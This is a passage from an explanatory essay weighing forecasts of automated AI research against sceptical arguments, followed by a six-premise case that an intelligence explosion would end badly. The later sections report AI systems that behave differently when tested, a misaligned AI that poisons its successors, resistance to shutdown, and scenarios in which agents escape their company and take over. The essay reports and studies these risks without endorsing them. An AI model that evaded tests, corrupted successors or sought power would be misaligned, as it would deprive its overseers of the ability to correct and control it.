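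Anthropic has also published a graph of how many of its research tasks fall at each level of automation. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that, by the company's figures, the share of work that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. Extending the graph gives a date of late 2027. Self-reported labour uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028. That date could be too early, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, or too late, because a plain exponential leaves out the further acceleration that automation would bring.

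The filtered simulation starts with thousands of possible histories of AI research, which the project's model generates using different assumptions about, for example, how quickly research taste improves. It keeps only those in which AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times normal by November 2026. In half of the remaining histories, a superhuman AI researcher exists by February 2027. This date is earlier than the straight line gives because, in the typical remaining history, AI already matched the median human researcher's taste in September 2026, and because the simulation counts the speed-up from further automation. Adding the requirement that the pace was 1.2 times normal in May moved the dates later, because the speed-up then grows more slowly in the remaining histories.

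February 2027 is the least trustworthy of these dates. The model gave the observed outcome less than one chance in 25, so it may be wrong, and any faults in it would also affect the simulated histories that matched that outcome. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a fault themselves but reached no firm conclusion.

Weighing all of this, each of the update's authors now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and together they give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, because since August the project has forecast only what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company did slow development, these systems would arrive later than forecast, but that wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong.

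### Other arguments for a short date

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, reached a similar date by an argument from mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

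He changed his mind because AI had gone so quickly from failing at school arithmetic to solving a Millennium Prize problem, which took it 88 hours. AI did this without showing much ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. That is a serious gap in mathematics, where a proof is only part of the understanding mathematicians want. Patel argues that AI companies have the opposite priorities. They want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and an experiment can settle that without any theory. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A researcher he knows argues that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas already in print.

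One critic replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since a system will learn to game a badly chosen measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also reports a study he paid for, which found that better data has contributed more than better model designs to progress in the first stage of training since 2019. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers work on without experts from other fields. This makes it more plausible that AI research can be automated. It is weaker support for his claim about experts in every field, because much of what they know has never been written down.

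Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He means systems much better than people at almost everything, a higher bar than TED-AI. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than 1%.

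Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more cautious about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He thinks a plan for AI should work whether or not it comes that soon.

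### One company's evidence

Nearly all the new data behind the November dates comes from inside Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the most important part. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment and saw only the public version, points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration.

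Mowshowitz replies that nobody should have needed METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. But the companies' own statements are the claims that an outside assessment was supposed to test. Their record does give those statements some weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

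The share of the acceleration that AI caused is the most disputed number. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, and that this may explain about as much of the faster progress as AI assistance does. If so, 1.7 is too high, and the February 2027 date comes from a filter that kept the wrong histories.

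### Small errors and large moves

Exponential forecasts magnify such errors. The project estimated that progress ran at 1.2 times its normal pace in May and 1.7 times in November, so AI's contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. If the true figure for May was 1.4, it doubled only every 7.4 months. Progress would reach five times its normal pace by July 2027 at the faster rate, but not until about the end of May 2028 at the slower one. A difference of 0.2 in one estimate, well within the uncertainty METR gives for its own figures, therefore moves the date by ten months. Mowshowitz makes the same point in general terms, and such errors can make the forecast date either too early or too late.

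The project's forecasts have also moved later and then earlier again. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a slightly stronger version of the automated coder was 2030. At the start of 2026 his date for the automated coder was early 2032, and by August it was January 2030. Twelve weeks later he expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder milestone, in 2027. Tadepalli calls people's recent updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

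A forecaster who follows the evidence will sometimes have to reverse direction, and one whose dates only ever moved earlier would be easier to suspect of bias. The size of the last move is a better reason for caution. If a single report can shift a careful forecaster's date by more than two years, another could shift it back by as much. That uncertainty weakens the case for 2027 in particular more than the case for a date within a few years. Kokotajlo's 80% range in August already ended in April 2030, and most of the methods would have to be wrong by years to put a superhuman AI researcher after that.

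People also disagree about what such a researcher would achieve. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, so it won't persuade someone who expects a lack of data from other fields to stop progress short of TED-AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted in late November, Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 and expected a large acceleration to follow. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years at only 10% to 20%. Such an explosion would be driven by better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep extracting progress from the same chips and data for long enough to cause one. His median date for full automation is 2040.

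## The case that self-improvement would slow down instead of running away

Erdil's doubt about the feedback loop is an old one, and many of the people who share it expect AI to become very capable. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and Walsh expected them to surpass it. Both deny that machines improving machines would then lead to runaway growth in intelligence.

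### Growth that has to last

Thorstad begins with how much growth an intelligence explosion would require. Chalmers imagined a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, and a year or two of fast growth may fall far short of that. At a steady 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of the idea therefore assume growth faster than exponential. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that a claim of such fast growth needs unusually strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little.

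Thorstad uses world population as a warning example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating trend to an infinite population by 2026. He cites a projection that the population will instead level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

In the comments on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses the paper, a reader argued that explosive growth might not have to last. A few days might be enough to break with the past, because the break comes when people stop being the smartest agents and lose control of their future. The reply in the thread was that a short burst would be like population growth since 1800, impressive but not a break in history. I think each is partly right. A short burst would fall far short of Chalmers's mouse comparison, but it could still decide who is in control.

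Another commenter thought the claim was less extraordinary than it sounds, since the world economy has been accelerating for much of history. Population also accelerated for much of that history, but then it stopped accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a middle case in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so an explosion doesn't need a curve as extreme as Bostrom's.

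In his 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended very low confidence in the singularity. In the published version, he softened this to "undersupported" and low confidence. The published claim is that the assumptions have not met their burden of proof, and new evidence could change that.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't change this pattern, because the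 problems themselves get harder. Even a small decline in returns would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

Chalmers suggested, in support of steady returns, that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to do what he did.

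Thorstad's closest comparison to AI is computer chips. Their capacity doubled about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. That rise undermines Bostrom's earlier argument from the same history that progress gets easier as machines improve, because he assumed that effort stayed roughly constant.

Falling returns in chip research don't show that a feedback loop would slow down. A commenter on *Summary* points out that research can speed up even as each step gets harder, provided that the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Chips improved about three-millionfold over forty-three years of doubling every two years. If better chips had been able to do the research themselves, an eighteenfold rise in difficulty would have mattered little. The commenter adds that Thorstad overlooked this possibility in a blog post but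 not in the paper. With falling returns, self-improvement could therefore either run away or stall, depending on how steeply returns fall in AI research.

### Measuring intelligence against resources

Thorstad's other main argument is that intelligence rises slowly with the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind hardware, it could grow exponentially only if hardware grew faster than exponentially. Thorstad invites anyone who disagrees to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially.

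The best reply comes from Walsh, another sceptic, who observes that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the claim means little until somebody chooses the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds exponentially.

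METR's time horizons, published after Thorstad's paper, also partly meet his challenge, since they have kept doubling. This doesn't refute him, because computing power was growing exponentially at the same time, but it does make "linear at best" a poor description of recent AI. A feedback loop depends on how much extra AI research a better system gets done, which neither scale measures directly.

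### Walsh's dog and the tipping point

Walsh uses Vinge's example of a sped-up dog's mind to argue that speed is not intelligence. A dog is unlikely to play chess, however fast it thinks. Like Hawkins, he argues that intelligence also requires experience and training, which a faster chip may not shorten.

This is a good argument against expecting faster computers to produce human-level AI by themselves. It is weaker once an AI can do research, because extra speed then multiplies an ability the AI already has. Patel, quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), estimates that today's systems work at about ten times human speed.

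Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had believed, and human intelligence is one region on a scale that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. It also isn't clear whether a machine would have to exceed the intelligence of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. Defenders of the tipping point answer that only people can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be clever enough to design a machine that could start runaway self-improvement. He allows that a tipping point may exist somewhere.

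A threshold doesn't have to assume that human intelligence is special, though. People happen to be the ones who build AI, so the loop closes when machines can do those people's jobs, wherever that falls on Walsh's scale. Biology offers some evidence that a modest-looking step can matter a great deal. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in response to another sceptic, notes that human brains work far better than those of other primates in a huge range of environments, including many that natural selection never prepared them for, such as the Moon. That makes thresholds more believable, but one example can't show whether the next step up would bring a comparable gain.

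Walsh also argued that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve your intelligence at it, and he considered this one of his strongest arguments. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but not deep learning itself, and people had worked hard for every advance in the algorithms. People also find it difficult to improve their own intelligence, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century.

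This argument is weaker now, because AI systems consist of software, and software is one of the things AI is best at. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Part of Walsh's distinction still holds. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's graph, which appears to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. He also warns against treating task automation, faster progress and an intelligence explosion as the same thing.

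Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have a natural ceiling, much as people seem able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that people are near this ceiling, but little reason to think that it is far above them. Finally, he argues that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential improvement can't keep up.

### The 70% calculation

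The writer Ramez Naam put numbers on that last idea in two posts, which are quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay arguing against him. Naam began with computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the problem. For the fastest and least accurate methods, it grows with the square of the size, N². If designing a mind were also an N² problem, Naam argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

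The figure comes from a square root. A designer with twice the ability does twice the work, but twice the work buys only √2 times the intelligence:

√2 ≈ 1.41

1.41 / 2 ≈ 0.7

There is a mistake in the starting point. The calculation assumes that a team of ability 1 can build only a mind of ability 1, yet in Naam's example the team has just built a mind of ability 2. His follow-up post starts from that fact and defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research. If the square rule still holds and every designer puts in the same amount of time, each mind's ability is twice the square root of its maker's:

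1 → 2 → 2.83 → 3.36 → 3.67 → … → 4

The first machine now builds a successor 41% better than itself, instead of 30% worse. Naam's broader conclusion still holds, because each gain is smaller than the last and the sequence never passes 4.

How reassuring this is depends on the exponent. The ceiling would be 2.8 if difficulty rose with the cube of intelligence, but 2,048 if it rose with the power 1.1. Naam was right that, on these assumptions, almost any exponent above 1 prevents a true runaway, but people would hardly notice the difference if the ceiling were two thousand times their own level.

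The ceiling also requires every mind to design its successor from scratch. AI developers don't work that way. Suppose instead that each machine inherits its maker's design and has to pay only for the improvement:

1 → 2 → 3.2 → 4.4 → 5.7 → 7.1 → …

In this case, ability rises by a similar amount each time, with neither a ceiling nor a runaway. *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes another assumption, that resources stay fixed. A more capable AI could obtain more hardware, and Naam himself noted that his curves left out the benefit of new hardware over time. With enough hardware, the amount of work the AI can do could grow faster than the difficulty, as it could have with chips.

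Naam took the square rule from chemistry by analogy, and the analogy doesn't show that designing minds follows it. Complexity theory mostly describes exact solutions to the hardest cases, which people seldom need. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is famously intractable, yet by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are intractable in a similar sense, and computers play both better than any person. Approximation has worked even for protein folding, one of Naam's examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins without simulating the physics exactly.

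### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam (2026) argues from data about AI instead of an analogy. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he grants that AI already helps to improve itself, and asks whether even a fully autonomous self-improvement loop would run away. He estimates from the best current data that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

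Yudkowsky's reactor gives a feel for the size of that gap. If strength corresponds to k, the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible, Naam's estimate puts k between 0.1 and 0.2:

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … ≈ 1.11

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25

Each advance would then lead to only 11% to 25% further progress before the effect ran out. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that the field needs better data.

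The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, summarizes its premises: AI can automate only short stretches of research; each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money; and AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating.

The last of these claims, that nobody sees any acceleration, is out of date. In a November assessment of Anthropic, METR found an acceleration and guessed that AI had caused most of it. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, which appeared about two weeks before the company's planned stock market listing. That is a reason for caution about the size of the effect.

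The premise about diminishing returns has held up better. In November the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had become more expensive. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The premise about short tasks also gained some support. According to Smith, OpenAI's data showed that AI still couldn't fully automate even the smaller research tasks.

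The acceleration doesn't by itself refute Naam's estimate, since a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research while AI takes over more of the work. But it suggests that data from before November may understate the loop's strength.

The significance of the factor of five to ten also depends on how much automation it already assumes. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an earlier sceptical essay, estimates that automating half of the tasks in AI research is roughly like doubling the staff, and automating 90% is roughly like multiplying it by ten. If Naam's factor describes today's partly automated research, further automation could close much of the gap, although adding researchers doesn't bring proportionally more progress when computing power is scarce. If the factor already assumes full automation, only better returns on research could close the gap, and the findings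 of Garicano and Imas make that look less likely.

The same essay explains how a real feedback loop can fail to sustain itself. Suppose a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets invests $5 million in research that makes the process 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year and needs more than sixteen years to recover the cost, so the savings can't pay for ever more research. The essay also proposes signs to watch for. Progress that continues only because spending grows exponentially would count against a takeoff, since spending must eventually level off. AI moving from routine coding to higher-level research would count in favour. By late 2026 both signs had appeared, which helps explain why well-informed people still disagree.

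### Three conclusions that people often confuse

A sceptic might doubt that human-level AI will arrive, that self-improvement will run away, or that AI will have large consequences. These are separate doubts, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, adds that beliefs about self-improvement, superintelligence and social change each involve a direction and a speed, so a person can accept the direction but dispute the speed.

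*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good described an intelligence explosion. It also uses this as evidence against superintelligence and AI catastrophe, which are separate questions. One chart shows research spending rising while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Even a real slowdown wouldn't show that existing systems are harmless, and El Louadi himself expects serious damage from job losses and concentrated power.

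Walsh rejects runaway self-improvement, but he expects AI to have large effects on work and war even without it. He thinks we may still reach superhuman AI by programming much of it "painfully ourselves". Lambert (2026) takes a similar view over a shorter timescale in *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that self-improvement is real and would bring a year or more of rapid progress, but no fast takeoff. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, AI would still have profound effects even if it stalled at a somewhat superhuman level.

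Thorstad concludes that if AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to compete with the leading system and people have time to respond, so one machine is less likely to take control of the world. He acknowledges that some arguments for catastrophe don't depend on a singularity. One by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith relies on more ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and social influence. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith's argument needs far more detail about how those powers would combine to cause a permanent disaster.

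Some forecasts of gradual social change depend on self-improvement not running away. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk that presents AI as a "normal technology", says that this framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Smith thinks the dispute may matter less than either side supposes. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he writes that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. If he is right, a slowdown would mainly give people more time to prepare, about fourteen years instead of one.

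## The case that an attempt would end badly

Extra time matters most to people who expect a successful intelligence explosion to end in disaster. They think that nobody knows how to meet Good's proviso about a docile machine, and that an intelligence explosion would leave very little time to find out. Different authors have supplied different parts of the argument, which together come to six premises:

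1. Repeated self-improvement would produce systems far more capable than people.
2. Nobody can yet reliably give such a system chosen aims, or check which aims it has.
3. Each generation builds and checks the next, so a hidden flaw can pass down the line, or a system can plant one.
4. Speed removes the chance to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems.
5. Many aims, if a far more capable system pursues them, conflict with human survival or control.
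6. Competition pushes developers on regardless.

If premises 1, 2 and 5 are true, a single system would be dangerous. The other premises are reasons its developers might not notice the danger in time, or might notice it and carry on.

### Premise 1: far more capable systems

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Its co-authors include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a month later. The paper points out that once people find a way to automate a task, computers usually go on to do it far better than any person. In Go, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year.

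Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most human activities have neither. Everything that sceptics say about self-improvement slowing down also counts against this premise. But the rest of the argument needs much less than a runaway. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run on the chips it already has. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours:

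10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000

The result could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Still, a workforce of millions could be hard to control even if none of its members were cleverer than the best human researcher. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said in a November lecture that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (reported in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

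### Premise 2: choosing and checking aims

Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final aim, so a machine would not become kind just by becoming clever. Hinton called being intelligent and wanting what people want "two very different things". Developers therefore have to supply the aims, but they have no direct way to do so. Greenberg's podcast interview with Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), contrasts things that people craft with things that they grow. AI systems are grown, in that nobody writes down their aims. Developers choose the data and the rewards, and the aims result from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour earns high rewards.

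Christiano helped invent the best-known method of this kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get high ratings will give the same answers as long as helping is the surest way to earn a high rating, so the ratings can't be used to tell them apart. Their answers will differ only when the second model finds an easier way to get high ratings.

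Tests have a similar weakness. In a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano warned that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. The most important situations to test are what Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "dangerous inputs", in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers cannot safely put a system in such a situation, so they have to infer how it would behave from safer ones. A system that can tell the difference has a reason to behave well in the safer situations whatever its aims.

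Many people find this too gloomy, because present systems plainly understand human values and mostly act on them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested to Carlsmith that models already contain an intricate representation of human values, and that holding them to an acceptable persona doesn't seem very hard. In the November discussion that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's AI is nice.

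The usual reply is that a system can understand human values without sharing them. In *AI 185 preference cascade*, Mowshowitz distinguishes "mundane alignment", which makes a model dependable in daily use, from alignment that holds when the stakes are highest. Good daily behaviour is evidence that training doesn't produce arbitrary aims, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model would behave in situations no model has yet been in.

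Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of their interview. Several approaches could do better together. If three of them had a 30% chance each, and the chances were independent, at least one would work about two-thirds of the time:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.657

They probably aren't independent, because every approach needs somebody to be able to tell whether it has worked.

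### Premise 3: flaws that pass down the line

In an intelligence explosion, AI would design the training, write the tests and read the results. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a single misaligned AI could then deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it. Chan and colleagues call this "poisoning" the development of successors. They add that people who are less involved in the research would lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

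The AI Futures Project made the same danger the turning point of *AI 2027*. In the story, a misaligned system called Agent-4 gets the job of designing its successor and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

Flaws could also build up without any plot. Suppose that each generation passes on the intended aims with 99% reliability, and that nobody repairs the failures. After twenty generations, the chance that the aims have survived is 82%. At 95% reliability it is only 36%:

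0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

This calculation is weak because it assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. A better AI researcher may also be better at finding mistakes that its predecessors missed, in which case reliability would rise from one generation to the next. But this helps only if the system doing the checking tries to do what the developers want. A great deal therefore depends on the first system to take over the research, which is also the last one that people can check mostly by themselves.

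If developers don't know how to choose the aims of a more capable system, a misaligned AI may not know either, and it would risk creating a rival by building a successor. That would be a good reason for it to be unwilling to build one, and Chalmers considered such unwillingness the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But an AI that is better at research than its developers might solve the problem before they do and keep the solution secret.

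### Premise 4: no time to learn from mistakes

Engineers learn a lot from the failures of weaker versions. Ord argues that self-improvement could remove this chance to learn, because each new model might be so far ahead of the last that society never experiences the ill effects of systems with intermediate abilities. He also expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, so that AI capabilities would pull ahead of safety research, deliberation inside the company, and the public's understanding of what was happening.

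Suppose a company needs three months to investigate a worrying incident. At today's pace of progress, its models will be three months more advanced by the time it has an answer. At ten times that pace, they will have advanced as much as they now would in two and a half years.

Yudkowsky uses the Chicago reactor to illustrate how narrow a safe margin can be, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. The reactor's output grew slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as short-lived fission products decayed. Without those late neutrons, k (the average number of new fissions each fission causes) would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died away. If k had reached 1.0006 without them, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that Fermi watched would have taken 1.4 seconds. Fermi could stay within the safe margin because he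 understood uranium atoms, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands the improvement of minds nearly as well.

Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from having moderate effects to having superhuman ability within a few months. He thinks developers should slow down now, while they build the means to slow down later. Gibbs quotes his reason: "we may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough".

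The main reason to doubt this premise is that AI might speed up safety research as well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith adds that the difficulty of evaluating some work also hinders the automation of capabilities research, so companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem. This reassures him only partly, because the solution might come too late in an intelligence explosion, and some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than work in any other field.

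Slower progress would not remove the danger. Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence and may come to dominate a system's behaviour. He thought fast progress made this worse, but he was scared even if people had several years.

### Premise 5: aims that conflict with human control

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would pursue many of the same things along the way. A machine whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible will prove more of them if it has more computers, if nobody switches it off, and if nobody changes its goal. Bostrom developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Such a machine could have reason to act against people without hating them, because they can switch it off and they use land, energy and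 materials that it could use for something else.

Yudkowsky says one way AI differs from a reactor is that uranium bricks never try to push a control rod back out. Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they expect that to be lethal.

Christiano has a more specific worry about training models to earn as much reward as possible. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he said such training could lead AI agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without much stronger alignment methods, and he thinks most people would probably die as a result. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported the statement at length in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告*.

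An AI could benefit from more power and still not try to seize it. Carlsmith suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast asking what the AI would gain from a takeover, how likely it would be to succeed, and how good its alternative is. To use made-up numbers, suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 60%. If people can satisfy most of what it wants, so that cooperation is worth 95, its chance must be above 95%.

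The premise is therefore strongest for aims that people can't or won't satisfy, and nobody has shown that training usually produces such aims. But an AI that values cooperation at 60 will behave well while its chance of success is 5%, so years of good behaviour under those conditions are a poor guide to what it will do when the chance is 90%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano have each described how software could defeat humanity. In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the proteins to build molecular factories. Christiano's scenario needs less new technology. As Häggström (2026) summarizes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents takes over the company that runs them, copies itself outside the company, spreads through the internet's infrastructure as billions of superhuman AIs, and then overthrows the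 US government.

In his lectures, Christiano added that an AI could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between people. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power. Neither scenario is evidence that a takeover would work, but Christiano's shows that an AI might make substantial progress toward one using only software and human confusion.

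### Premise 6: competition

Developers who accepted the first five premises could stop, but Christiano thinks competition makes this unlikely, because each developer can say that if it doesn't build the system, someone else will. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the company's oversight committee sees evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned but votes to keep using it because a Chinese rival is close behind.

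Ord expects self-improvement to raise the stakes of such a race. Being a few months behind today means being slightly less capable, but after a large acceleration it could mean being far less capable, and the leader might win the whole race. But a leader that far ahead could also slow down and still stay ahead, as long as nobody could steal its work.

If an AI company slowed down for safety today, an adversary could probably steal its models or methods and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first, which he thinks would take at least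 several months and possibly a year.

This premise is the easiest for people to make false, because it depends on what they decide. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Employees of the leading Western companies, including some of their chief scientists, have asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. OpenAI's two-week pause in July showed that a company can stop part of its training after a scare, but stopping for a year because of something that hasn't happened yet is much harder.

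### Which premises matter most

The argument depends most heavily on premise 2, that nobody can reliably choose or check an AI's aims. If developers could do both, they would catch inherited flaws, and a fast pace would be much less frightening. The argument depends next most on premise 5, because a capable AI would have little reason to fight people if training mostly produced aims they could satisfy. Speed and competition make an existing problem harder to fix, but neither would turn a well-meaning system against people.

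Two risks still deserve attention because an intelligence explosion would add them. Models could pass flaws on to their successors, and people would have less time to correct them. A company can withdraw one bad model, but it may be unable to recover if that model has already designed the next five.

People who accept most of the premises still give very different odds. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" on the fastest path of development, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*.

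His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year allows a rough check. If nobody slows down, he puts the chance of a takeover in that year at significantly more than 10%. Assuming that a takeover requires superintelligence, the chance of one after superintelligence arrives is well above

0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.30

This estimate is high, but it leaves room for things to go right. According to Häggström, the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan is the hope that AI will discover how to align its successors, and Christiano expects a bad ending if AI finds nothing new. Much of the difference between a 50% estimate and near-certain extinction depends on whether that hope is reasonable.

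The argument has changed little. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. Someone who rejected the premises then should not accept them now just because the dates are closer. The new evidence is about how fast AI is advancing and how current systems behave.

### Capabilities that outrun defences

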